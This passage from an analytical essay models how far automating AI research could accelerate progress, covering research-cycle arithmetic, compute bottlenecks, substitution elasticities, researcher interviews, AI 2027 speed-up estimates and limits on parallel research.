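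The second reply works only if the smaller system is still large enough to learn from. A critic asked whether any number of experiments on models the size of GPT-2 could have led to tool use or to models that reason step by step. Such models are too weak to show whether a method for teaching those skills has worked. The objection is therefore strongest for new abilities. Researchers can more often measure savings in compute on small models, although the two innovations from 2017 to 2023 suggest that even those measurements can mislead.

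### A research cycle with numbers in it

Comparing the three companies gives an overall guess but doesn't show how the fast researchers spend their time. A simple model of the research cycle can show this. In an illustrative ten-day cycle, a researcher spends six days thinking, which includes design, coding and interpretation, and then waits four days for the experiment to run.

*Pseudocode for the model*, an unfinished draft of a simulation, divides experiments in a similar way and also keeps the running time fixed as AI improves.

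If researchers think 50 times faster and do the same amount of thinking per experiment, the six days shrink to 6/50 = 0.12 days. The cycle takes 4.12 days, and the speed-up is

10 / 4.12 ≈ 2.4

This is Amdahl's law with 60 per cent of the work made faster. Even infinitely fast thinking would raise the speed-up only to 2.5.

By their own clock, however, these researchers work for six days and then wait 200 days for a result. They would probably prefer to spend some of that time planning a better experiment. Let h be the amount of thinking per experiment, in days of thought at human speed, and suppose the progress from one experiment is proportional to h^0.6. Thinking takes h/s calendar days, so the pace of progress is proportional to

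h^0.6 / (h/s + 4)

One per cent more thinking raises the progress from each experiment by 0.6 per cent. It also lengthens the cycle by one per cent of thinking's share of the cycle. More thinking is therefore worthwhile as long as it takes up less than 60 per cent of the cycle, and the best plan is the one where it takes exactly 60 per cent. With a four-day run, that means

h/s = 4 · 0.6 / 0.4 = 6 days

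The answer is six calendar days whatever the value of s. Human researchers do best with six days of thinking, and researchers who are 50 times faster also do best with six calendar days, in which they get through 300 days of thought. The number of experiments stays the same, and each one yields more. The speed-up is

50^0.6 ≈ 10.5

The exponent of 0.6 therefore corresponds to the original split of six days of thinking and four of experiments. If researchers today divide their time well, the share they spend thinking equals the exponent.

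METR (2026) used the same reasoning to estimate how much AI helps human researchers. If researchers spend half their time coding, and AI lets them produce eight times as much code but helps with nothing else, METR's formula gives a gain of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. Amdahl's law would give only 1.8, because it assumes that they write the same code as before in less time, while METR's formula includes the benefit of writing more code.

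The two plans also need different amounts of experiment compute. Researchers who do the same thinking per experiment finish 2.4 times as many experiments, so they need 2.4 times as much computing power to run them. A laboratory can't follow this plan if other teams already keep its chips busy. Researchers who think for longer run the same number of experiments as before, so the only extra chips they need are the ones that run the researchers themselves.

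Some forecasting models treat these two kinds of gain separately. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), automated coding lets a project carry out experiments faster, while automated research judgement helps it choose better experiments and learn more from them. Further improvements in coding matter less as experiment compute becomes scarce, and progress in the fastest scenarios can come from better judgement alone.

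The cycle model also makes it clearer when the symmetry argument works. If thinking became 50 times slower and every experiment still needed the same amount of thought, the cycle would stretch to 304 days and progress would be about 30 times slower, while thinking 50 times faster would make progress only 2.4 times faster. If researchers can instead adjust how long they think, with the 0.6 exponent, the loss and the gain are both a factor of 10.5. Someone can therefore consistently believe that SlowCorp would do terribly and that AutomatedCorp would be only a little faster than NormalCorp, but only if they think each experiment needs a roughly fixed amount of thought and gains little from more.

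The figure of 10.5 is close to Greenblatt and Lifland's lower estimate of 10 but doesn't independently support it, because their estimate also includes 50 times the staff and better researchers. If those two changes help at all, a total speed-up of 10 implies an exponent on thinking speed below 0.59, and their best guess of 20 implies one below 0.77.

### Why 0.6 may be too high

The split between six days of work and four days of running the experiment gives the right exponent only if every hour of work improves the experiment in the same way. Much of that work is coding and debugging, which an experiment needs to run at all. Suppose coding and debugging take four days, and spending longer on them adds nothing. The other two days are spent choosing and designing the experiment. Design is then a fifth of the ten-day cycle, so the exponent on design time is 0.2. When thinking becomes 50 times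 faster, the coding takes 0.08 days, and the best plan is to spend about one calendar day on design in a cycle of 5.1 days. Each experiment gets about 25 times as much design work and yields 1.9 times as much progress. The laboratory also runs about twice as many experiments, so the overall speed-up is 3.7, about a third of the earlier figure for the same ten-day cycle.

The interviews also suggest a low exponent. Forethought asked its five researchers how much faster the experimental part of a project would go if AI copies spent more time thinking about how to design the experiments. Four estimated speed-ups of 10 to 15 per cent, 15 per cent, two to four times and two to five times. The fifth gave no number but thought it would help less than removing all bugs. If the 30-fold thinking speed means 30 times as much thought per experiment, an exponent of 0.6 would make the experimental part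 7.7 times as fast. The researchers' estimates correspond to exponents between about 0.03 and 0.47. If the work were also spread over the 30 copies, there would be up to 900 times as much thought, and the same estimates would imply even lower exponents.

More thinking has benefits beyond better design. The same researchers expected gains of between 5 per cent and fivefold from experiments without bugs, and one expected better prioritisation to speed up a whole project by 10 to 100 times. These gains must overlap a great deal, because that researcher put the overall speed-up at only 20 times, with 60 years of progress taking three. Across all five researchers, the overall estimates ran from about 2 to 20 times. The interviewers knew all five through their professional networks and thought them most representative of people who expect fairly fast progress.

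The disagreement about design is partly about how much experiments differ in value. One interviewee thought that the value of experiments probably follows a power law, with a few worth far more than the rest, and that AI researchers might run more of the valuable ones. If thinking longer means drawing up more proposals and running the best, then under a power law the value of the best proposal grows as a power of the number of proposals. An exponent of 0.6 requires the top fifth of proposals to hold a little over half the total value, which is not especially unequal. If the values instead follow a bell curve, increasing the number of proposals from 20 to 1,000 raises the best one only from 1.9 to 3.2 standard deviations above the average, and each further increase adds less.

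Both calculations assume that researchers can recognise the best proposal before they run it, which is a much stronger assumption than the power law. Another interviewee argued that many people already choose experiments well and that noise in the data limits how much better anyone could get. More thinking can also improve a proposal instead of adding another, so counting proposals may understate the value of more thinking. *Pseudocode for the model* separates this kind of judgement from speed. A team with judgement T draws T experiments at random and runs the one that offers the most progress per unit of working time, while faster thinking only shortens the steps.

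Fast thinkers also don't acquire experience 50 times faster. *You can't skip exploration*, an essay on the role of experiments in research, argues that even the best and fastest reasoner would still have to run them. The exception is a field with a perfect simulation, where researchers could experiment on that instead. Elsewhere, research judgement comes from seeing how experiments turn out, and it goes out of date as the field moves on. In the cycle model, the fast researchers see one result every ten days, just as people do, but their field moves 10.5 times as fast, so they have to rely on each result for 10.5 times as much new work. An exponent that was right at the start could therefore fall as they moved further from the results that formed their judgement.

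The assumption of a fixed four-day run could instead make the estimated speed-up too low. Forethought's interviewees suggested that AI researchers could monitor every experiment constantly and stop it as soon as the answer was clear. If that cut the run to two days without making it less informative, the best plan would have three days of thinking, and the speed-up would rise from 10.5 to 13.8.

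## Experiments and other slow steps as the limit

Some researchers expect that neither more copies of an AI nor faster ones would speed up AI research much, because they believe something other than thinking limits its pace. They name three different obstacles.

The one they mention most is scarce experiment compute. On any given day a laboratory has a fixed stock of chips, and its teams already keep them busy. A researcher with a good idea joins a queue, and a thousand more researchers with good ideas make the queue longer. One critic of fast forecasts adds an argument from hiring: AI companies have plenty of money, so if a shortage of engineers were holding them back, they would already have hired more. (The argument is weaker for the very best researchers, whom a company may not find at any price.)

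Long training runs are a different obstacle, and more chips don't necessarily remove it. Suppose each generation of a system needs a three-month run, and researchers can't plan the next run until they have seen the results of the last one. The laboratory then gets four runs a year. To progress ten times as fast, it has to learn ten times as much from each run or find a way to learn without full runs.

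Finally, AI systems may not yet be able to do some of the work. If people still have to do a tenth of it at their old pace, Amdahl's law caps the speed-up at a factor of 10, even in a laboratory with unlimited chips. Full automation would remove this cap, but chips would be just as scarce and training runs would take just as long.

### How scarce experiments put a ceiling on progress

Economists usually represent scarce compute with a constant-elasticity production function, which builds research effort E out of thinking L and experiment compute K:

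E = [a·K^ρ + (1 − a)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

K and L are multiples of today's amounts, so K, L and E all start at 1. The weight a, between 0 and 1, is the importance of compute.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily thinking can replace compute. If wages rise by one per cent relative to the price of computing, a laboratory minimising the cost of a given research effort will raise its ratio of compute to researchers by σ per cent. At σ = 0, research needs thinking and compute in a fixed ratio, so extra thinking achieves nothing without extra compute.

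With equal weights and σ = 0.5, ρ is −1 and the function becomes

E = 1 / (0.5/K + 0.5/L)

If K stays at 1 while L grows, the term 0.5/L shrinks towards zero but 0.5/K stays at 0.5. E therefore can't exceed 1/0.5, or 2, so even unlimited thinking only doubles research effort. Ten times as much thinking already gives an E of 1.82, and a hundred times gives 1.98. AutomatedCorp, with 2,500 times the thinking, would be so close to this limit that it would hardly matter whether a modeller treated it as having more researchers or faster ones.

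The same steps work for any σ below 1, because ρ is then negative and L^ρ goes to zero as L grows. The ceiling is

(1/a)^(σ/(1 − σ))

With equal weights, the ceiling is 1.2 at σ = 0.2, 16 at σ = 0.8 and 512 at σ = 0.9. A ceiling exists whenever σ is below 1, but as σ gets close to 1 it becomes too high to matter in practice. At σ = 1 the function becomes the product K^a · L^(1−a), which has no ceiling, and with equal weights 2,500 times the thinking gives 50 times the research effort. When σ is above 1, enough thinking could make up for having no experiments at all.

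Amdahl's law corresponds to σ = 0.5, so it describes researchers in the cycle model who do a fixed amount of thinking per experiment. Researchers who can usefully think for longer behave as though σ were 1.

The ceiling also depends on the weight a, which equals compute's share of research spending if a laboratory chooses its mix of staff and chips well. The Information, a news site, reported that OpenAI spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024. Those figures put compute's share at 59 per cent, which lowers the ceiling from 2 to 1.7 at σ = 0.5. If λ is also 0.5, the pace of progress would rise by a factor of at most 1.3, the square root of 1.7.

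### Estimating σ from wages and chip prices

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ for AI research in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They collected data on DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and the Chinese developer DeepSeek from 2023. That gave them 27 observations, each covering one company for one year.

They inferred σ from how the companies responded to prices. Computing became much cheaper over the period relative to researchers' wages. If a laboratory can't easily replace researchers with chips, it keeps a similar mix as computing gets cheaper, and salaries take up a growing share of its budget. If it can replace them easily, it buys so much more computing that the share going to chips grows. In symbols,

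ln(K/H) = constant + σ · ln(w/r)

where H is the number of staff, w the wage and r the price of a unit of computing. The slope of the line through the data is the estimate of σ. This treats people as the only source of thinking, which Whitfill and Wu consider safe up to 2023 and borderline for 2024.

The first estimate of σ was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. Simulating errors in the data, to allow for doubts about its accuracy, raised the standard error to 0.66. On this estimate, if wages double relative to the price of computing, a laboratory uses six times as much computing per employee. Thinking and compute would then be easy to substitute for each other, and a fixed supply of compute would not put a ceiling on research progress.

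But a given amount of computing may have been worth more to a researcher in 2014 than in 2024. If useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the biggest training runs, the relevant measure is the number of such experiments a laboratory can afford. Whitfill and Wu therefore also ran a version that divides research compute by training compute. Training runs grew faster than computing got cheaper, so the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. The laboratories still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, as they would if researchers were a poor substitute for experiments.

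The second estimate of σ was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18 (0.42 with simulated errors). A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra thinking is useless without extra experiments.

With the larger standard errors, the range within two standard errors of the first estimate is roughly 1.3 to 3.9. The same calculation for the second estimate gives an upper limit of about 0.7. Neither range includes 1, so whether there is a ceiling depends on which version is right.

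The weakest data are on research compute, which laboratories don't publish. Whitfill and Wu divided each laboratory's training compute by three, because The Information had reported that ratio for OpenAI in 2024. In the second version, this gives every laboratory the same number of frontier experiments in every year, although the aim is to estimate how that number responds to prices. They acknowledge that the second estimate "could be badly wrong" if the true ratio has changed a lot.

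The first version has better data, but it fails a check. If raw computing power were the right measure, adding the size of training runs to the regression should not have changed σ, but σ fell from 2.58 to about zero. Whitfill and Wu have said they would pick the second version if they had to choose. The check isn't decisive, though, because if both versions are wrong, the added variable can make the estimate worse.

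Both versions also assume that laboratories buy the cheapest mix of researchers and computing at market prices. But some laboratories got computing through partnerships, such as Amazon's $4 billion investment in Anthropic, and paid staff largely in shares that later rose sharply in value. One reader guessed that Anthropic would gain more from doubling its researchers than from doubling its chips, even though it spends more on chips. If that guess is right, Anthropic isn't buying the cheapest mix.

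The result is therefore inconclusive. Better data could settle which version fits the past, but a σ measured from ordinary hiring may not hold when thinking grows a thousandfold. If σ falls as thinking becomes abundant, progress could speed up at first and then stall.

### What five researchers expected

In March 2024, Forethought interviewed five researchers, who answered a similar question from experience. They imagined a company with 30 fast copies of every employee, and so 900 times as much thinking. The company's experiment compute keeps growing at the recent rate, and the copies run on extra chips, so they don't use any of the compute meant for experiments.

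Forethought's overall range of 2 to 20 times leaves out the lowest individual estimate, which is 1.5.

| Researcher | Progress that would take people... | ...takes the automated company | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years | 2 years | 1.5 |
| 1 | 10 years | 4 to 5 years | 2 to 2.5 |
| 1 | 30 years | 10 years | 3 |
| 2 | 5 years | 18 months | 3.3 |
| 3 | 60 years | 3 years | 20 |
| 4 | 3 years | 0.3 years | 10 |
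| 4 | 10 years | 3 to 4 years | 2.5 to 3.3 |
| 5 | 3 years | 1 year | 3 |
| 5 | 10 years | 1 to 2 years | 5 to 10 |

Most of the five named the running time of experiments as the main constraint. One said experiments were already waiting for chips, so extra thinking would not help enormously. Another listed many things worth improving, from network architecture to the choice of training data, but said testing each one would still take compute. Some fields, such as robotics, also need data from the physical world, so the thinking there would have to go into building laboratories that return results faster.

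They expected AI copies to help more with small experiments than with large ones. Most of the work in a small experiment is writing the code, which the copies would do quickly. There is less to improve in large experiments, because researchers usually find the bugs at small scale first and already plan the use of chips carefully.

The researchers disagreed about whether the speed-up would last. One thought that once the easy advances had been made, further improvements would bring less and less without more computing power. Another expected a shift as important as the invention of transformers within three to ten years, and thought abundant thinking would bring it much sooner. Researcher 4's estimate falls from 10 to about 3 over the longer period, while the estimates of researchers 1 and 5 rise.

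In the constant-elasticity function with equal weights and λ = 1, 900 times as much thinking gives a speed-up of 2 if σ is 0.5 and of 20 if σ is about 0.93. People can therefore agree that compute is the main constraint and still differ tenfold about the result. The estimates were also quick guesses by five people, made before AI systems wrote much of the laboratories' code.

### Tasks that stay slow

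Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, applies similar mathematics to the separate tasks that make up research. (He is not the Charles Jones of the 1995 growth model.) In his model, progress depends on an average of the outputs of all the tasks, in which the weakest outputs count most, and a parameter θ sets how strongly they count. His main example, θ = −1, corresponds to a σ of 0.5 between tasks.

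Jones gives the laboratory a fixed budget that it can move between tasks. In official statistics, labour accounts for about two-thirds of spending on research and development, and machines, buildings and materials account for the other third. Suppose that everything in that third becomes infinitely productive. The tasks it covers no longer slow the research, which by Amdahl's law multiplies progress by 1.5. The laboratory can also move the money it spent on those tasks to people. It then spends 1.5 times as much on people, which multiplies progress by 1.5 again, for a total of 2.25.

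AI is only one kind of research machine, and better language models don't improve other kinds, such as telescopes. If AI accounts for half of the machine tasks, the ceiling falls to 1.44.

Progress speeds up far more when AI takes over more of the human tasks than when machines get better at the tasks they already do. Even with infinitely productive machines, progress can speed up at most 4-fold if AI takes over a quarter of the human tasks, 9-fold if it takes over half and 225-fold if it takes over nine-tenths. A tenfold speed-up therefore requires AI to take over slightly more than half. If AI takes over four-fifths, machines need to be only about ten times as productive as they are now for the same speed-up.

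Jones applies this to the "country of geniuses in a datacenter" imagined by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, in which millions of AI copies think 10 to 100 times as fast as people. If θ is −1 and more than half of the human tasks in a field can't be done on a computer, these AIs would speed up that field less than tenfold.

Jones's evidence for θ comes partly from an earlier study of hundreds of scientific and technical fields, which found a median of about −1. That study looked at how the abilities of different people combine, so applying its result to machines is an assumption. Jones also points to his own subject, economics, which has not advanced at anything like the rate of computing, even though a computer can do in a minute a regression that would take him a lifetime by hand. This is good evidence about machines that take over one narrow task, but weaker evidence about systems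 that take over nearly all tasks.

Jones thinks that AI could multiply progress enormously in fields where the work is almost all thinking, such as pure mathematics or software design, and much less where experiments are a large part of the work. AI research involves both software design and a great many experiments. If AI did all the human work at OpenAI infinitely well, and compute started at 59 per cent of research spending, the ceiling in this model would be 2.9. This is higher than the 1.7 from the constant-elasticity function because the laboratory can spend its former salary budget on chips, provided that chips are available to buy.

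### Whether AI 2027 bets against Amdahl's law

Much larger speed-ups appear in AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI surpasses people at every cognitive task by the end of 2027. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) give the estimates behind it in *Takeoff Forecast*. They define four milestones and estimate how much faster algorithmic progress would be at each one than with people alone. They also estimate how long people would need to reach the next milestone without AI or extra computing power.

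| Milestone | What the AI system can do | Speed-up | Years for people to reach the next milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | All the coding in AI research, as well as the best human coder | 5 | 4 (15% chance of 0) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The whole job of the best human AI researcher | 25 | 19 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than the best human | 250 | 95 |
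| Artificial superintelligence | Every cognitive task, vastly better than the best human | 2,000 | – |

At each of the first three milestones, the laboratory can run 30 times as many copies as it has human researchers, and each copy finishes tasks 30 times as fast. The years in the last column add up to more than a century, but with the speed-ups, the median forecast for the whole stretch is about one year.

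The estimate of the first speed-up already accounts for slow steps. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose coding becomes about 100 times faster but expect progress to become only 5 times faster, because the laboratory still has to wait for experiments, discuss results and choose what to do next.

Steve Newman (2025), in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, objected to the later figures. For a 2,000-fold speed-up, the work that AI can't accelerate must be less than one part in 2,000 of the total. In an example from the discussion of his post, AI development consists of 200 activities, and AI is no better than people at ten of them. If each of those ten takes at least 0.1 per cent of the work, progress can speed up at most 100 times. Newman thought that some activities were likely to remain slow in this way, because developing AI also involves collecting and cleaning data, designing tests, checking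 safety and probably much that nobody has listed.

The scenario's creators had anticipated the objection. They imagined an AI system that chooses experiments far better than people do but cannot help carry them out, which takes half of the researchers' time. Amdahl's law would cap the speed-up at a factor of two, but the actual speed-up could be higher because the laboratory would learn more from each experiment. Newman replied that this argument holds when progress is the product of two factors, but not when it depends on many different activities.

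Kokotajlo answered that the forecast had taken these bottlenecks into account, though he stressed how uncertain it was. Ryan Greenblatt, who was not involved in writing AI 2027, argued that a superhuman AI researcher must, by definition, match the best people at whatever part of the job would otherwise hold it back, and do it 30 times faster, so no work remains at human speed. He asked Newman to imagine a billion copies of each of the thousand best mathematicians working on pure mathematics, all thinking 1,000 times as fast as people. He expected progress to be more than 1,000 times faster, so an objection to the same speed-up in AI research would have to be about compute.

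In *Updates from Comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, Newman withdrew his claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress once each milestone was reached. He had taken "AI researcher" to mean a narrower set of skills, and with the broader definition he thought the milestones themselves might take longer to reach. He still found the largest speed-ups hard to accept, because even small problems with the supply of compute, real-world data or human experts would prevent them.

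Greenblatt's reply is correct, but it works partly by definition. Tasks that are hard to automate now delay the milestone instead of reducing the speed-up after it. The reply also doesn't change how much experiments slow progress. Greenblatt noted that by the time progress is 1,000 times faster in the scenario, the AI systems think 100 times as fast as people. Faster thinking alone can speed up progress at most 100-fold, so more copies or better research must contribute at least another tenfold, and a good deal more if the AI systems spend much of their time waiting for results.

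Greenblatt thought the speed-ups in AI 2027 were too high, but he also thought that people would need less time between milestones than the forecast assumed. The forecasters' successor model (AI Futures, 2025) puts the full automation of coding about three to five years later than their earlier model did, in significant part because it assumes smaller speed-ups until AI research is fully automated.

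### Getting more out of each experiment

The main argument against a low ceiling is that better research could make the same chips more useful. In the constant-elasticity function, if each unit of compute becomes q times as useful, K rises to q·K and a ceiling of 2 rises to 2q.

Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days*, a later essay by Newman, gives an example of how large q might have to be. The essay puts the final speed-up in AI 2027 at 2,500. AI systems could reach it by choosing experiments 10 times better, learning 5 times as much from each, avoiding bugs that would have wasted half of them, and using 25 times less compute per experiment:

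10 × 5 × 2 × 25 = 2,500

Newman calls any one of these a remarkable achievement. Even slightly smaller factors would also reduce the product considerably, and if every factor were half as large, the total would be about 156. The factors probably overlap too, since a researcher who chooses experiments well already avoids many that would teach little.

The case for much better choices rests on differences between people. Greenblatt guesses that the median employee of an AI company is about 10 times worse than the best at using compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland define a superintelligent AI researcher as one that is twice as far above the best person as the best is above the median, measured in multiples. That would make it 100 times (10 × 10) better than the best person at using compute. Greenblatt calls this a naive extrapolation. He considers it reasonable because he sees no sign of the gains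 slowing within the human range, though nobody knows whether they continue beyond it.

This argument gives more support to expecting large gains from better researchers than from more copies or faster ones. A thousand copies with the median employee's judgement may just choose a thousand mediocre experiments. Faster researchers can use the extra time to plan, but the interviewees who quantified this benefit were evenly split between small and large gains.

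Smaller experiments would also help. Whitfill and Wu include a factor x for how far researchers can extrapolate from small runs to large ones. If a run a thousandth of the size is as informative as a full one, x is 1,000, and the laboratory can run a thousand times as many useful experiments. They keep x fixed, which doesn't affect their estimate of σ. But an AI system that could extrapolate from runs 1/25 the size that people need could run 25 times as many useful experiments, and it would get this gain even if σ were zero. However, some methods don't work at all at small scale.

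Experiments also need less compute as methods improve. If a new method halves the compute needed to train a system of a given ability, a laboratory can train twice as many such systems on the same chips. Whitfill and Wu point out that this doesn't increase the number of near-frontier experiments. The same method makes the largest training run more powerful, so a test at a hundredth of that run's size uses as many chips as before. The reduction in compute therefore helps with questions that researchers can answer on systems of a fixed ability, but not with questions about what happens at the frontier.

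Some improvements need few large experiments. One of Forethought's interviewees named prompts, fine-tuning (adapting a trained model to a particular job), and the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. Fine-tuning uses a small fraction of a laboratory's compute, and this researcher thought it was limited more by a shortage of talent than of chips. Another suggested that most of the AI workers should write training data for the next system. A third expected them to earn money that the company could spend on more chips.

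## Limits on how many researchers can work at once

A laboratory with fully automated research and spare chips could still run out of useful work for more copies of its AI researchers. Trammell, who heads economics at Epoch AI, argued this in a July 2026 article accompanying a longer technical paper. He still thinks automating research will probably bring a technological explosion. But the usual models assume that adding researchers always speeds up a laboratory, which he finds implausible for workforces as large as AI would allow.

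His argument begins with a difference between goods and ideas. An economy that doubles its workers, machines and land can make at least twice as many goods, because it can duplicate everything it did before. Doubling the number of researchers is not guaranteed to double progress, because a second team might repeat the first team's work, and a second paper describing the same algorithm is no use to anyone who has the first. Extra researchers speed up progress only as far as a laboratory can divide the research into different tasks, carry them out at the same time and combine the results.

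Standard models partly account for these limits by setting λ below 1. In these models, a laboratory can still reach any pace by adding enough researchers, since going x times faster takes x^(1/λ) times as many. At λ = 0.5, for example, a million times as many researchers make progress a thousand times faster.

### The robot factory

Trammell asks readers to imagine trying to make a factory produce robots faster or more cheaply. No number of today's engineers, using today's tools, could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes. They would have to find possible improvements, put them in place and test them, and would probably need several rounds of this before the factory worked any better.

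The law of motion, by contrast, implies that enough engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes. Suppose 100 engineers would take five years to double it. Ten minutes is about 1/263,000 of five years, so at λ = 1 the factory would need 263,000 times as many engineers, or about 26 million. At λ = 0.5, it would need 263,000² times as many, or about seven trillion.

The error doesn't matter for human engineers, because no factory will ever hire that many. But there could be far more AI researchers. Chan and colleagues estimated that OpenAI's hardware could run 20 million of them, which is already close to the lower figure. A smaller λ doesn't fix the error. At λ = 0.1, the number of engineers needed for the ten-minute doubling becomes unimaginably large, but the equation then also predicts that doubling an ordinary team speeds it up by only 7 per cent.

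Trammell claims that the tools available at any moment limit how much research effort can be useful at that moment. He doesn't claim that physics sets this limit. If the engineers had an accurate simulator of the production line, they could test many changes at once, and a factory with much better robots might be able to rebuild itself quickly.

### A ceiling in the law of motion

He calls the missing input "parallelization technology", meaning whatever a laboratory uses to divide, carry out, coordinate and combine the work of many researchers. Effective research input then depends on whichever is scarcer, the raw input or the technology for using it. Trammell's article puts this in words. In the notation of the law of motion, let R be the raw input and M the most that current tools can put to use, both as multiples of the human workforce. Then

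E = min(R, M)

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · min(R, M)^λ

When R is below M, this model is the same as the standard one. Above M, extra researchers add nothing until the tools improve. If M is 100 and λ is 0.5, having 100 times as many researchers raises the pace tenfold. Having 10,000 times as many also raises it tenfold, whereas the standard model predicts a hundredfold increase.

Parallelization technology such as Anthropic's agent teams coordinates many AI agents so that a single project can use more computing power at once. *Agon* (2026) describes a more ambitious system, a research factory that advances many projects side by side, with separate stages for ideas, proposals, experiments and papers. Running many projects is fairly easy because each one reuses the same instructions. The main difficulty is deciding which projects to advance, which drafts need criticism, which results to hand on and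 which lines of work to stop.

In practice, the benefit of extra researchers would surely fade gradually rather than stop suddenly at M. The minimum of two inputs is the constant-elasticity function with σ = 0, and a softer version has a σ between 0 and 1. With equal weights and σ = 0.5, useful input rises gradually towards 2M. It still has a ceiling, so the argument doesn't depend on a sudden stop. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Trammell, allow for this by letting progress respond less to research inputs as some other input becomes scarce. They add that a self-sustaining acceleration can therefore end after it has begun.

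The bigger difficulty is that nobody knows M. Trammell thinks parallelization technology has usually improved fast enough that a shortage of researchers limited research more than M did. If so, R was below M in most of the data from which economists estimated λ, and a model with a ceiling fits those data as well as one without. Economists therefore can't use the data to justify assuming a constant exponent for a workforce a thousand times larger, or to determine whether the ceiling is ten human workforces or a million.

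*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* has a similar-looking limit that comes from work AI can't do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) shows that research capacity can't exceed the smaller of two quantities. One is human and AI labour added together. The other is

L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

where L is the number of human researchers, α is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. At σ = 0.5, the limit is 100 human workforces when AI can do 90 per cent of the tasks and 10,000 when it can do 99 per cent. It disappears as α approaches 1. Trammell's ceiling remains after full automation, because a workforce made up entirely of AI systems still has to divide its work.

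### Why AI research can't all happen at once

Trammell argues that even a laboratory with a huge number of chips could not skip the sequence by running every possible experiment at once and keeping the best result. A model with ten trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, would have 2 to the power of ten trillion possible versions even if each parameter could take only two values. Storing them all with today's technology would take a structure so large that light would need vastly longer than the age of the universe to cross it.

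No laboratory would search that way, but the same arithmetic applies to much smaller problems. Suppose researchers have six design choices to make, each with ten options, and the best option for each depends on the choices before it. If they make the choices in order, they need six rounds of ten experiments. To settle all six in one round, they have to test every combination, which takes a million experiments. With a thousand experiments per round, they can settle three choices at a time and finish in two rounds.

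Each tenfold increase in experiments per round lets the laboratory settle one more choice per round, so a hundredfold increase makes this research three times faster and a 100,000-fold increase makes it six times faster. With a constant exponent of 0.5, the 100,000-fold increase would make it 316 times faster. The example is a worst case because the choices affect one another. If they didn't, 60 experiments in a single round would settle all six, so a sixfold increase would make the research six times faster.

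Real problems lie somewhere in between. SkyPilot's *scaling autoresearch* describes an AI agent that used 16 chips to improve the training of a small language model. The agent tested six model widths in one round instead of six rounds, and its grids of 10 to 13 experiments revealed interactions between settings that testing one setting at a time would have missed. It took about 8 hours to reach a result that a simulated agent running one experiment at a time reached in about 72 hours. SkyPilot makes software for running jobs on many chips, so it was testing its own product, and 16 chips are far fewer than a laboratory has.

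Each training run also takes time that extra chips may not shorten, because some of its computations must wait for earlier ones.

Even with instant experiments, the researchers would have to avoid repeating each other. Trammell argues that a million AI researchers are useful only if they can make different plans, learn from one another's results, spread out across promising directions and combine their findings. At any moment, only a finite number can coordinate in this way. Raising that number is itself a research problem, so a laboratory can't solve it overnight by assigning all its spare copies of the AI to it.

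Faster chips reduce the time needed for computations that must run in sequence, but they do little to stop researchers from repeating each other's plans. Dividing the work better reduces this repetition without shortening a three-month training run. If sequential computation and repetition both limit the laboratory, addressing only one may barely increase the number of researchers who can work at once.

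### Three cases after automation

In the standard model, progress keeps accelerating after full automation if λ exceeds β. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* adds that A then grows without limit in a finite time, even with a fixed stock of chips. Forethought concluded that AI software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which in the standard model implies this kind of unlimited growth.

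Trammell accepts one direction of this inference. If software had improved more slowly than research inputs grew, automating the research on fixed inputs would not produce an explosion in his model either. But if software improved faster, his model has three possible outcomes, depending on how quickly parallelization technology improves:

- If the ceiling rises at least as fast as research input, it never gets in the way, and the standard prediction holds.
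- If it rises more slowly than research input but faster than the technological frontier, an explosion still happens, but later.
- If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once, but growth doesn't keep accelerating.

A simple version of the model shows how much these cases can differ. Let the ceiling rise as A to some power μ, while raw research input rises in proportion to A, as it does when better methods let the same chips run more copies. Once the ceiling binds, the growth rate of A is proportional to

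A^(λμ − β)

so it keeps rising only if μ is greater than β/λ. With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.25, the dividing line is at μ = 0.5. Let research input start exactly at the ceiling, and let A start at a growth rate that would double it in a year.

| How the ceiling rises | Growth rate once A has risen 16-fold | What happens in the equation |
|---|---|---|
| As fast as A, or faster | 2 times the starting rate | Explosion after about 5.8 years |
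| As A^0.75 | 1.4 times | Explosion after about 11.5 years |
| As A^0.5 | Unchanged | Steady exponential growth |
| As A^0.25 | 0.7 times | Growth slows |

The last row is worse than any of Trammell's three cases, but the equations allow it. Every row uses the same λ and β, so even someone who knew both exactly couldn't predict an explosion without knowing μ. In practice A would not become infinite on the dates in the table, because some other limit would stop it first.

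In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) ran a simulation based on trends in AI progress. With software research fully automated and 5 per cent automation in other sectors, it reached a singularity within six years. They found that bottlenecks don't overturn this result if the automation of tasks advances fast enough. That answers the objection that people will still have to do some of the work, but automating tasks faster doesn't by itself help a fully automated workforce divide its research. If the limit on how many researchers can work at once rises too slowly, the same automation could lead to a later explosion or to none.

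### How far identical copies raise the ceiling

The strongest reason to doubt that the ceiling will matter soon is that AI systems may be far easier to organise than people. Trammell himself makes this point, noting that new copies don't need years of education before they can join in. He expects that replacing human researchers with machines could produce a large one-time jump in how many can work together, but he stresses that the ceiling would still be finite.

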